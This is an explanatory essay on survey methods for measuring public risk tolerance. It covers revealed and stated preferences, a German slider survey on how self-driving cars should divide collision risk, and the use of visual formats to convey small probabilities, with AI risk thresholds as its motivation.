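# Using graphical risk trade-off surveys to measure public tolerance for AI risk

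## What does it mean to ask the public how much risk is acceptable?

Surveys of risk tolerance ask people how much danger they would accept from a technology in exchange for its benefits. Researchers have run them since the 1970s, on subjects from nuclear power to vaccines. The answers matter to regulators, and those in aviation and nuclear power already work to numerical limits on risk. The decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff explained that such limits are appealing because an agency can settle the value questions when it writes its standard, and technical staff can then check compliance without making a new ethical decision in every case.

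Advanced AI has no agreed limit of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies building the most capable systems did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists deciding what risk to accept as an open problem. One possible aid is the method used in a German survey, where people dragged a picture of a self-driving car between two other vehicles to divide the risk of a collision. Nobody appears to have published a study using this method for advanced AI, so the case for adapting it rests on evidence from driving, medicine, safety economics and AI polling.

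### Risk, perception and tolerance

In safety work, risk means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues take this definition from an international safety standard and prefer it to a broader one that also counts opportunities as risks. A common shortcut is to multiply probability by severity to get the expected harm. This is useful, but it treats some very different situations as the same.

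Suppose one technology kills one person every year. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people, and otherwise kills nobody. Expected deaths are one a year in both cases (1 × 1 and 0.001 × 1,000), yet a person could reasonably find the second much worse. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes a common way to model that reaction, in which the social cost of losing N lives in one accident is N raised to a power *a* greater than 1. If *a* is 1.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, the thousand-death accident counts as much as about 4,000 single deaths, which makes the second technology roughly four times worse than the first.

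Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based on the death toll alone would work. They asked 21 women to rate ten hypothetical accidents. The number of deaths predicted how much suffering the women attributed to each accident, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they wanted put into preventing another. Those ratings depended more on whether the accident was evidence of a wider problem. An accident caused by a badly designed steering system in a new car model is such evidence, unlike a bus skidding on ice. The sample was tiny, but a second study with 78 students had similar results. With deaths held constant, the students' ratings of an accident as a warning signal correlated 0.94 with their ratings of its seriousness.

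So people can agree on the expected deaths and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Two terms help to keep the disagreement straight. Risk perception is how large or worrying people think a risk is. Risk tolerance is how much risk they are willing to accept for a given benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, give a simple formula that connects them:

willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

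Here *b* is the person's attitude to risk, with a higher *b* meaning more caution. Setting the left side to zero gives the most risk the person would accept, which is the perceived benefit divided by *b*. Suppose Anna and Ben both rate a technology's benefit at 60 and its risk at 40. If Anna's *b* is 1, her limit is 60 and she accepts. If Ben's *b* is 2, his limit is 30 and he refuses. Carla has the same *b* as Anna and also rates the benefit at 60, but she refuses because she rates the risk at 70. Ben refuses because he tolerates less risk than Anna, and Carla because she thinks the technology is riskier, but a poll that recorded only their refusals would not show this difference.

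Polls about AI often fail to separate how likely people think a harm is, how worried they are about it, and how much risk they would accept. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an item on whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", rated from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). This is a reasonable measure of general attitude but a poor guide to tolerance, because someone who picks 5 might think harm is likely but mild, think it is unlikely but terrible, or just see little benefit.

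Other surveys separate the questions better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk how probable an AI catastrophe was and, separately, what priority the problem deserved. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured concern about twelve kinds of AI risk, then perceived risk and willingness to adopt for each of ten applications. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked participants to rate whether each development would happen within a decade, how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and how positive it was overall. Willingness to adopt comes closest to acceptance, but a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show how much more dangerous the system would have to become before the respondent rejected it.

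### Inferring the limit from behaviour

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find the limit of acceptable risk without asking anyone. His 1969 article in *Science* relied on revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from what people do or buy. According to Slovic and colleagues, Starr assumed that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident records and economic data should show what people find acceptable. He also had to assume that these preferences last long enough to be useful for prediction.

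Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, then estimated the risks and benefits of several voluntary and involuntary activities. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists his three main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable. People seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

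These results did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen reanalyzed the same data. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting power was 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones, it was about 6 after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, leaving three data points. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times the risk for involuntary ones. The mining result was also fragile, since the relation between risk and extra pay was close to a straight line once they subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the basic work.

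The benefit estimates were no more reliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by considering how much national output might depend on it. Otway and Cohen showed that using industry sales instead would give a figure closer to $100. They accepted that benefit and accepted risk are related in some way, but thought it unlikely that a simple mathematical law could describe the relation.

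Starr had not asked readers to rely so heavily on his numbers. In January 1970 he wrote to the Stanford biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised the article in a newspaper column, and stressed that the analysis was approximate and exploratory. He said he had only tried to describe the balance society had struck, not to advocate it as a standard.

### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead collected stated preferences, which are preferences people express in answer to a hypothetical question. Their participants, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, considered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power.

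Some participants rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scaled the rest against it, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then judged whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it could or should change. The instructions explained that a risk is acceptable when further safety is not worth what it would take to achieve. Dividing the perceived risk by the factor gave the acceptable level. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise online in 2013, the participants who had rated risks scored motor vehicles at 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

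In the 1978 survey, half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer, and only 10% were that it could be riskier. This is evidence against Starr's assumption that the existing balance of risk and benefit is roughly what people want. The survey gave him some support on benefits, since acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, but the correlations were modest (0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits).

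Voluntariness mattered less than Starr had thought. It had almost no correlation with perceived risk in the 1978 survey (0.08), whereas dread, a gut-level fear of the hazard, had a correlation of 0.64. Slovic and colleagues report from this and later surveys that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also affect what people accept. Because many of these qualities go together, the researchers reduced them to two broad dimensions, how much dread a hazard evokes and how unknown it seems. Laypeople who strongly dreaded a hazard tended to want strict regulation to reduce its risk. Experts paid more attention to expected deaths per year. Laypeople could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, so part of the disagreement came from the two groups meaning different things by "risk".

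Some of the 1978 findings have held up better than others. The 2013 replication had only 75 participants, drawn from a more varied American population, and came 35 years later, so a clean comparison is impossible. The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had changed little (a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original), but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Participants gave handguns the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet on average wanted almost no reduction. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that in 66% of judgments, participants now rated the present risk as acceptable, up from 40% in 1978, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer. Surveys of this type seem to measure perceived risk fairly reliably, but they have a weaker record on tolerance, which is what a regulator would want them to measure.

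Defenders of revealed preferences can argue that accident and wage data come from decisions with real consequences, while a survey respondent loses nothing by answering carelessly. The survey's own instructions called the task "difficult, if not impossible". Before the 1978 study, Starr had warned in a letter to Lederberg against policies drawn "from the viscera rather than from the brain", which fits the worry about dread.

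The reply is that behaviour is hard to interpret, because people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. Accident records also contain only the risks that existed. Otway and Cohen add that preferences may change because technology changes society, which makes the past a doubtful guide. Neither objection seems to rule out the method it criticises, so it makes sense to use both methods where good records exist.

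### Why AI researchers have to ask

For advanced AI, good records mostly don't exist. Koessler and colleagues identify three usual ways to set an acceptable level of risk: studying revealed preferences, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. They point out that there is little data from past AI incidents, and that there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. Starr could count deaths on roads and in mines, but there are no deaths to count from a catastrophe that has never happened, and a sufficiently bad one would leave no chance to adjust by trial and error.

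People's use of a chatbot may show that they accept its risks to themselves, but it is weak evidence of whether they accept a small chance of disaster for everyone, since refusing to use the product would hardly change that chance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and observes that developers currently set it implicitly through the safety measures they choose. Applying Starr's method to those choices would therefore measure the developers' tolerance rather than the public's. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against leaving this decision to industry because appetites for risk differ between sectors and countries, and damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic elsewhere.

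Cost-benefit analysis can still be used, but somebody has to decide how much benefit justifies a given chance of harm. Asking the public is one way to inform that decision, but it is only worthwhile if the answers are meaningful. Problems with the older surveys suggest what to check.

A stated limit counts as a *calibrated tolerance* if it passes three tests. One is scope sensitivity, which means that the answer changes by a sensible amount when the size of the risk or the benefit changes. Someone who would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident killing 100 people should normally demand a lower chance if the accident would kill a million. Giving the same answer to both questions suggests that the respondent is expressing a general attitude and ignoring the numbers. The example of the two technologies illustrates that there is no single correct rate of change, but an answer that doesn't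 change at all is hard to defend.

The limit should also be stable across equivalent wordings. "One in 1,000 people will die" and "999 in 1,000 people will survive" describe the same outcome. If the tolerated risk differs greatly between the two wordings, a policymaker could use the choice of wording to set the limit.

Finally, the limit has to be on the same probability scale as the risk estimates it is compared with. The 1978 method does not meet this requirement, because its acceptable level of 6.3 for motor vehicles is relative to the least risky item on a list. That number cannot be compared with an estimate that a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a certain harm. Both numbers also need to refer to the same harm and the same period. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century, so if the question doesn't state a period, a respondent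 who accepts "1%" could mean 1% per year, per decade or per century.

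## How did the driving survey work, and what did it find?

A car's position within its lane affects who is at risk. If the car moves away from a cycle lane on its right, it becomes less likely to hit a cyclist and more likely to hit an oncoming car on its left. Human drivers choose their position by instinct, but a self-driving car needs a rule, and the people who write that rule decide how to divide a small risk between people on the road.

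Krügel's doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes patents in which Google and the self-driving company Waymo set out rules of this kind. In some, the car compares manoeuvres by how bad and how likely each possible outcome is. Another describes a car that moves away from a lorry for its own safety, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side.

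The German survey was meant to find out what laypeople would want such a rule to do. Krügel and Uhl (2022) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, an early write-up of the survey, that engineers mainly try to make collisions as rare as possible, without considering how many people a collision would kill. Ethicists had mainly asked whom a car should hit when a crash is certain, which ignores probability. The survey let people trade the probability of a collision against the number of people it would kill.

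### Placing the car

Respondents first read a description of the traffic situation and answered two control questions to check that they understood it. They then saw a picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. They could move the car left or right through 99 positions by dragging it or pressing arrow keys, and they left it where they thought it should drive.

According to the instructions, the chance of a collision was very small but above zero. The yellow car could hit only one of the other two vehicles, more likely the closer one, and any collision would kill everyone involved. A red bar under each of the other vehicles showed the probability of hitting it. The combined probability was lowest when the yellow car was exactly in the middle and grew exponentially as it moved to either side.

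Making every collision fatal is artificial, but it makes the responses easier to interpret. In real traffic, someone who gives a cyclist extra room might be thinking about how easily cyclists get hurt. In the survey, severity depended only on the number of people involved, so a respondent who moved the car off-centre was accepting a higher chance of a collision to change who would be in it.

Krügel and Uhl drew up 29 situations. They put one to five people in each of the other cars, and in some situations replaced the car on the right with a cyclist. The yellow car was sometimes empty, and sometimes respondents had to imagine riding in it. When both other vehicles were cars, some respondents saw the fuller car on the left and others saw the mirror image.

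Each respondent saw one randomly chosen situation, and the yellow car started from a random position. Seeing only one situation makes scope sensitivity harder to achieve, because respondents have no earlier answer to compare theirs with. Someone who sees a car with one person in it and then a car with five can tell what the researchers are varying, and may change their answer to look consistent. If groups who saw different numbers of people still put the car in different places, the numbers probably mattered to them.

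### Who took part

The researchers registered the survey's design, sample size and planned analysis before running it online in December 2021. A panel company recruited people aged 18 to 69 to match the German population by age, gender and federal state. Half were women, the average age was 44, and 93% had a driving licence. They were not especially looking forward to self-driving cars, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6.

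Krügel and Uhl call the sample representative, and it was representative on those three characteristics. However, only 1,807 of the 4,104 people (44%) answered both control questions correctly, and the rest did not go on to place the car. People who pass a comprehension check probably differ from those who fail it in education, patience or ease with diagrams, and the panel company did not match the sample on any of these. The results therefore describe Germans who understood the task. Studying that group is defensible if the aim is to learn what people prefer once they understand a trade-off, but using it to estimate what the whole public prefers leaves out most of the people who tried to take part.

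### What respondents chose

When the yellow car was empty and each of the other cars held one person, respondents put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When one of the other cars held more people, the yellow car's average position was always closer to the car with fewer. Krügel and Uhl compared each situation with its mirror image, such as five people on the left and one on the right against one on the left and five on the right. The average position differed in every pair (t > 3.4, p < 0.0011, so chance is an unlikely explanation).

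They also fitted a regression line to estimate the size of the effect. For each one-point rise in the ratio of passengers between the two cars, respondents left 2.33 more positions of space beside the fuller car (standard error 0.59). Going from one passenger in each car to five in one and one in the other raises the ratio from 1 to 5, which implies a shift of about 9 of the 99 positions. Allowing for sampling error, the shift could be anywhere from about 5 to 14 positions.

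Respondents left the fuller car 3.63 fewer positions of space when it was on the right than when it was on the left, even though the trade-off was the same. This difference was as large as the effect of raising the passenger ratio by about one and a half points. In three situations with an empty yellow car (one person on the left against two, three or five on the right), the average position was not clearly different from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people may have been thinking of the emergency corridor that German drivers must leave between the leftmost lane and the others. A survey that showed the fuller car on only one side could not have separated this effect from people's concern for the passengers.

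Respondents who imagined riding in the yellow car answered similarly. All the mirrored pairs again differed (t > 2.49, p < 0.015), and the slope was 2.03 (standard error 0.57), close to the 2.33 for the empty car. In five of the eight situations with unequal numbers, the average position was significantly away from the middle, the safest place for the respondent.

A passenger in the yellow car dies in any collision, which complicates this comparison. With four people on the left and one on the right, a collision kills five or two instead of four or one, so the ratio of deaths is smaller. The researchers therefore included situations with an empty car and the same death tolls, such as five people against two, and found no significant difference in any of these pairs (p > 0.42). This is consistent with people treating their own life like anyone else's but does not prove it, because the standard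 errors are large enough that respondents with their own lives at stake could have moved the car noticeably less without the survey detecting it.

The evidence on cyclists was weaker. With one person in the car on the left and a cyclist on the right, respondents gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could easily be due to chance (t = 1.72, p = 0.088). When the car on the left held four or five people, respondents kept the yellow car further from a cyclist on the right than from a car there with one occupant (t > 2.18, p < 0.031). In their 2022 write-up, Krügel and Uhl also reported that respondents adjusted less to passenger numbers when a cyclist was present, but the slope of 1.77 (standard error 0.64) is too close to the 2.33 found without a cyclist to show a real difference. In the published 2024 study, they described the two trends as similar, with a small overall shift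 in the cyclist's favour. Since every collision was fatal, the cyclist's greater vulnerability could not explain the extra room. Krügel and Uhl suggested that it might be fair for cyclists to bear less risk because they impose less on others.

Other characteristics predicted little. The slider's random starting position had no detectable effect on the final one, which is reassuring. Respondents were willing to pay an average of €12.86 for a coin toss that might win them €100, far below the expected winnings of €50. Those who would pay more did not place the car differently, so the slider does not seem to measure a general appetite for risk. In the empty-car situations, people who solved a well-known trick question about the price of a bat and a ball gave the fuller car about 3 positions more room. Krügel and Uhl took this as a sign that more reflective people care more about numbers. The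 evidence is thin, because the puzzle made no difference in the other two groups, and with eight characteristics tested in three groups, one result of that strength would be expected by chance.

These findings depend on respondents having known that the middle was safest. To check this, the researchers invited back a random subset of participants and showed them a car with five people on the left and a car with one person on the right. The respondent was in the yellow car. The researchers asked 51 participants to place the yellow car where their own chance of a collision was lowest, and the average position was 49.5 (standard error 1.75), which is the middle. Another 57 chose between two pictures, and 50 picked the one with the car in the middle. On a final question without pictures, 99 of the 108 (92%) answered correctly. So most respondents who moved the car off-centre probably knew they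 were adding to their own risk, though the check covered only people who had already passed the control questions.

### How much did the extra lives count?

A shift of 9 positions could reflect strong or weak concern for the people in the fuller car, depending on how quickly the collision probability changed with distance. Krügel and Uhl say the probability grew exponentially but don't give a rate, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

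Suppose that the probability of hitting a vehicle at distance *d* is proportional to e^(−*kd*), where a larger *k* means that the probability falls faster with distance. Let nL and nR be the numbers of people who would die in a left or right collision, and let *x* be the car's shift to the right of the middle. Expected deaths are then proportional to

nL × e^(−*kx*) + nR × e^(*kx*)

Moving right reduces the first term and increases the second. Expected deaths are lowest when one more small step would add as much to the second term as it removes from the first, which happens when the two are equal. Solving for *x* gives

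*x* = ln(nL/nR) / 2*k*

With five people on the left, one on the right and an empty yellow car, *x* is 0.805/*k*.

Suppose that a car in the middle has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each of the other two cars. A million such encounters would cause two collisions and six deaths on average. At the position that minimises deaths, the chance of hitting the full car falls to about 0.45 in a million, while the chance of hitting the other rises to about 2.24 in a million. Expected collisions rise by a third, from 2 to about 2.7 per million encounters, but expected deaths fall by a quarter, from 6 to about 4.5. An engineer minimising collisions would therefore position the car differently from one minimising deaths.

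The table compares the shift that would minimise deaths with the 9.3-position shift implied by the regression. The last column gives the weight, on a scale where one death counts as 1, that would make the 9.3-position shift the best choice.

| Assumed *k* | Distance over which collision probability halves | Shift that minimises expected deaths | Weight on five deaths implied by a 9.3-position shift |
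|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 17 positions | 20 positions | about 2 |
| 0.086 | 8 positions | 9.3 positions | 5 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 positions | 5.4 positions | about 16 |

The same answers are compatible with three different attitudes, depending on the value of *k*. If *k* was about 0.09, the average respondent behaved like someone minimising expected deaths. If it was 0.04, they counted five deaths as only about twice as bad as one. If it was 0.15, they gave the larger accident extra weight, as in the models that raise the number of deaths to a power above 1.

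The survey shows that people wanted to protect the larger group even if that meant more collisions, but it does not give an exchange rate between collisions and deaths. Even knowing the true value of *k* would not fully settle that rate, because respondents saw red bars without numerical probabilities, and their choices depended on how they read the bars.

The survey also doesn't show the most risk respondents would accept. Every position of the slider carried some chance of a fatal collision, and respondents could not answer that the car should stay off the road. They could only choose how to divide a risk that the researchers had already set. Respondents could therefore have chosen position 58 whether they thought self-driving cars were very safe or far too dangerous.

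In earlier experiments, the same researchers did provide probabilities. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked whether a car should make accidents as unlikely as possible or balance their probability against their severity. According to Krügel, the three studies had 1,011 American participants, each of whom judged one dilemma.

Krügel and Uhl began with the standard trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. They then gave the group of five a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of survival. The share of participants who would divert the trolley fell gradually as the group's chances improved. When the group had an 80% chance of survival, 49% of participants would still divert it.

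Five people with a 20% chance of dying make one expected death, the same as one person who is certain to die. People who care about expected deaths should find these options equally bad and split evenly between them. People who find the question hard and guess should also split evenly, so an even split at most suggests that respondents care about expected deaths.

Another study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that could endanger either five road workers or one. The accident probability was always 1% for the single worker and 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2% for the group. These are the trolley probabilities divided by 100, and the answers were almost identical. That seems reasonable for a question about who should bear a risk, since making both options a hundred times safer does not change which is better. But questions about dividing risk are a poor guide to how much risk is too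 much, because a person's answer can stay the same while the total danger changes a hundredfold.

### Certain death and small risks

Krügel and Uhl were surprised that people gave up some of their own safety, because an influential set of experiments had suggested they would not. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans about cars that could not avoid killing someone. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save one.

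The participants were much less keen to own such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine riding with another person, such as a family member, and to rate how likely they would be to buy a car that minimised casualties, on a scale up to 100. The median answer was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. Most participants also opposed making the sacrifice compulsory. In the last study, the median likelihood of buying was 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties and 59 if it did not. The researchers called this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to drive the car that saves the most lives but want a car that protects them for themselves. They also warned that regulation could lead to more deaths overall if it put people off buying self-driving cars that would prevent many other crashes.

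The Moral Machine, a much larger project that published its results in 2018, also treated deaths as certain. Its website showed visitors pairs of unavoidable outcomes and collected almost 40 million judgments from 233 countries and territories. Krügel lists the three strongest preferences as sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Some preferences varied in strength between groups of countries; the preference for the young, for instance, was weaker in a group made up largely of East Asian and Islamic countries. Like the German survey, the project found that the number of people at risk matters, but the finding that people want their own car to protect them comes from Bonnefon and colleagues.

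Krügel and Uhl explain the contrast by the difference between certain and possible death. Bonnefon and colleagues had asked people to buy a car that would certainly kill them in the situation described. Krügel and Uhl compare the difference to rescuing a child from a burning building, which more people would attempt if they had some chance of surviving. This explanation is plausible, and the slider also let respondents protect others at little extra risk to themselves. Close to the middle, a small move barely changes the passenger's own risk, because the chance of hitting one car falls almost as much as the chance of hitting the other rises. In the illustrative model with *k* at 0.086, moving 2 positions raises the passenger's chance of dying by about 1.5%. Moving 8 positions, roughly what respondents did with five people against one, raises it by about a quarter. If the chance started at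 two in a million, that increase would mean one extra death in two million encounters.

Another possible explanation is that the two surveys asked different questions. The German respondents said where the car *should* drive, which is a moral judgment. Bonnefon and colleagues had found similar moral judgments. Even people who imagined a family member in the car rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale. Their selfishness appeared when they said what they would buy, which the German survey didn't ask. Someone could well place the yellow car generously and then choose a car that stayed in the middle. To show that the dilemma goes away when the risks are small, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions.

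A study that used risk of injury instead of certain death falls somewhere between the two. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments in which participants programmed their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected the choice. This supports the idea that people respond to how much danger they would face. It also suggests that fewer people want their own car to put the passenger first than the purchase ratings imply.

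The researchers acknowledged that the German respondents had nothing at stake. They were not sure that people had identified with the passenger in the picture, and they proposed repeating the study with money that participants would lose if "their" car had a collision. That would be a better test, but the losses would have to be large or the collisions fairly frequent. With a realistic collision probability, hardly anyone would lose money, so being generous would still cost participants almost nothing on average.

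### Eight countries

Krügel and Uhl later ran an experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries, published as *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025). In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of simply minimising the probability. The balance they struck hardly differed between countries. Krügel and Uhl also report that the social dilemma disappeared in every country, and they conclude that countries could agree more easily on how cars should handle everyday risks than on how they should crash.

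This is good evidence that the main German result was not specific to Germany. But Krügel and Uhl found no country in which cyclists received more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify, whereas the German respondents had seemed to give them a little extra room even with vulnerability ruled out. That extra room for cyclists was most likely a small effect or due to chance, as its p-value of 0.088 in the simplest comparison already suggested. The evidence for a preference for protecting larger groups is much stronger.

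### How planning software makes the same trade-off

Engineers have begun to build this kind of balancing into the software that chooses a car's path and speed. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) cites Krügel and Uhl's international survey, so at least some of the people who design these systems know about the work. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making a car consider other people's risk as well as its own.

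The researchers measure risk as the expected severity of a collision. Their software calculates it twice for every nearby road user, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. The two figures can differ because a collision may be far worse for a cyclist than for the people in a car, or because a driver may not see a car in the blind spot and so cannot predict what it will do.

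The planner then minimises one of three quantities, along with a penalty for straying from the planned route and speed. The egoistic cost contains only the car's own risk and the altruistic cost only the risk to others. The collective cost is the average of the two:

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 traffic scenarios at junctions, merging points and on a highway. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, varying how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move. In one left turn across traffic, the egoistic car went first, while the cars using the other costs stopped to let another vehicle pass.

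Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner, which ignored the car's own risk, exposed the car to much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. These are changes in calculated risk from a simulation with important simplifications. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand.

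A car that accepts slightly more risk to spare others does roughly what the German respondents asked for. But the planner needs exact weights, and the researchers chose to count the passenger's risk and other people's risk equally. People in another society might want the passenger's risk to count for more or less, and whether designers should defer to that preference is a separate question. The slider answers cannot supply the weights because the respondents never saw the probabilities they were trading. A survey meant to set the weights would have to show people the probabilities, as the road-worker experiment did, and people would have to be able to understand them.

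## Do pictures and sliders help people judge small risks?

Small probabilities confuse many people even when no trade-off is involved. Krupnick and colleagues review the problem in *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop volume. In one American survey they describe, 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. In another, about bus travel, the amount people would pay to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 did not clearly differ from the amount they would pay to lower it by 7 in 100,000.

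Economists use payment questions like these because theory predicts how the answers should change. If the sums are small compared with a person's income, twice the reduction in risk should be worth about twice as much. But when Hammitt and Graham asked Americans about air bags, respondents would pay only 23% more for a reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000. Comparing answers in this way tests scope sensitivity, so it is also useful for surveys that don't involve money. Researchers have tried to improve the answers by showing the risks in pictures.

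### The main formats

An icon array is a grid of dots, blocks or human figures in which the coloured ones represent people who come to harm. A 2% risk appears as two coloured figures among 100, so readers can count the people harmed and also see the 98 who escape harm. In one animated version, from Witteman, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues' *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics* (2014), the coloured blocks appeared one at a time, so someone with a 30 in 100 risk had to wait 30 times as long as someone with a 1 in 100 risk.

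Bar charts show probability as length. This makes two risks easy to compare, but a bar for a tiny risk is too short to see on a scale that runs to 100%.

A risk ladder is a scale with a probability on each rung and familiar dangers beside some of the rungs. A reader who has no feel for "1 in a million" can see that it lies between an American's yearly chances of being killed by lightning (about 2 in 10 million) and by fire (about 1.5 in 100,000). Equal distances on a linear ladder add equal amounts of risk, while on a logarithmic ladder they multiply the risk by the same factor, often ten, which leaves room for very small probabilities.

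People generally understand risks better from pictures than from numbers in text, but no format is clearly the best. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* (2021) quotes a systematic review that found improvements from both icon arrays and bar graphs, "with neither being clearly superior". In *Too Worried to Judge* (2018), for example, participants rated a 20% and a 33% chance of illness differently when they saw icons, but gave them equivalent ratings when they saw frequencies.

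Pictures may help less than people think. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (2025) compared seven ways of showing a risk. For a risk of 2 in 100, women said they understood an array of 100 human figures best. For a risk of 0.4 in 100, they rated words lowest, and their ratings of words varied the most. But when asked which of two risks was larger, they did about equally well with every format.

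Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 218 findings from 99 articles and judged most of the evidence weak or insufficient. There was stronger evidence that people remember risks better from arrays of human figures than from arrays of blocks, and that they calculate better with a labelled bar chart than with the bars or the numbers alone, and with rates that share a denominator. The last finding suggests that the 32% who had trouble with 5 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 might do better if the second were written as 10 in 100,000.

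Pictures can also change how people feel about a risk they have understood. The icons in *Too Worried to Judge* had a stronger emotional effect than the frequencies, and *Graphs versus numbers* (Dambacher, Haffke and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which graphs that drew attention to probabilities made people more cautious about gambles. In *Narrative visualizations* (2025), by contrast, people who saw a static chart of the risk of catching COVID-19 at a ten-person Thanksgiving dinner became less concerned about it, although they judged the size of the risk much as other participants did. In a survey of tolerance, a picture that corrects a misunderstanding makes the answer more accurate. But if the picture only changes how worried people are, it is hard to say whether their answer with it or without it is closer to their real tolerance.

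### Twice the safety for twice the price

*Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) reports the best test of whether pictures make people respond to the size of a small risk. Americans stated how much they would pay for a side-impact air bag that would lower their yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. Some started from a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 and others from 2 in 10,000, so the air bag reduced risk twice as much for the first group. Each person valued only one reduction, just as each respondent in the later German survey saw only one traffic situation.

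The researchers recruited people by random telephone dialling, posted them a packet, and rang back one to three weeks later for an interview of 20 to 25 minutes. The interviewer asked whether they would pay a given price for a reduction in risk, then asked about a higher or lower price depending on the answer. Three groups each had a different visual aid and a fourth had none. Two of the aids were ladders, one linear and one logarithmic, marked with familiar risks and comparisons to communities (a risk of 1 in 10,000 is like one death in every small town). The third was an 11-by-17-inch sheet of 25,000 dots, with a page of comparisons to show how large that number is, such as that it is roughly the number of days from birth to age 70. On that sheet, the larger reduction in risk equalled two and a half dots and the smaller one slightly more than one.

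A preliminary analysis in the EPA volume gives results for 1,104 interviews. The ratio in the table is the payment for the larger risk reduction divided by the payment for the smaller one. The theoretical ideal is 2, and a ratio of 1 means the size of the reduction made no difference. The 95% intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the same analysis.

| Visual aid | Respondents | Ratio of payments | 95% interval |
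|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Linear ladder | 288 | 1.37 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 264 | 1.65 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| 25,000 dots | 275 | 1.92 | 1.3 to 2.9 |

Without a picture, the median respondent would pay about $233 for the smaller reduction and $257 for the larger. With the dots, the median respondent would pay about $159 and $306. In the published version, Corso and colleagues concluded that payments depended on the size of the reduction when respondents saw any of the three aids, but not when they saw none. The dots and the logarithmic ladder gave results consistent with payments proportional to the reduction, but the linear ladder did not.

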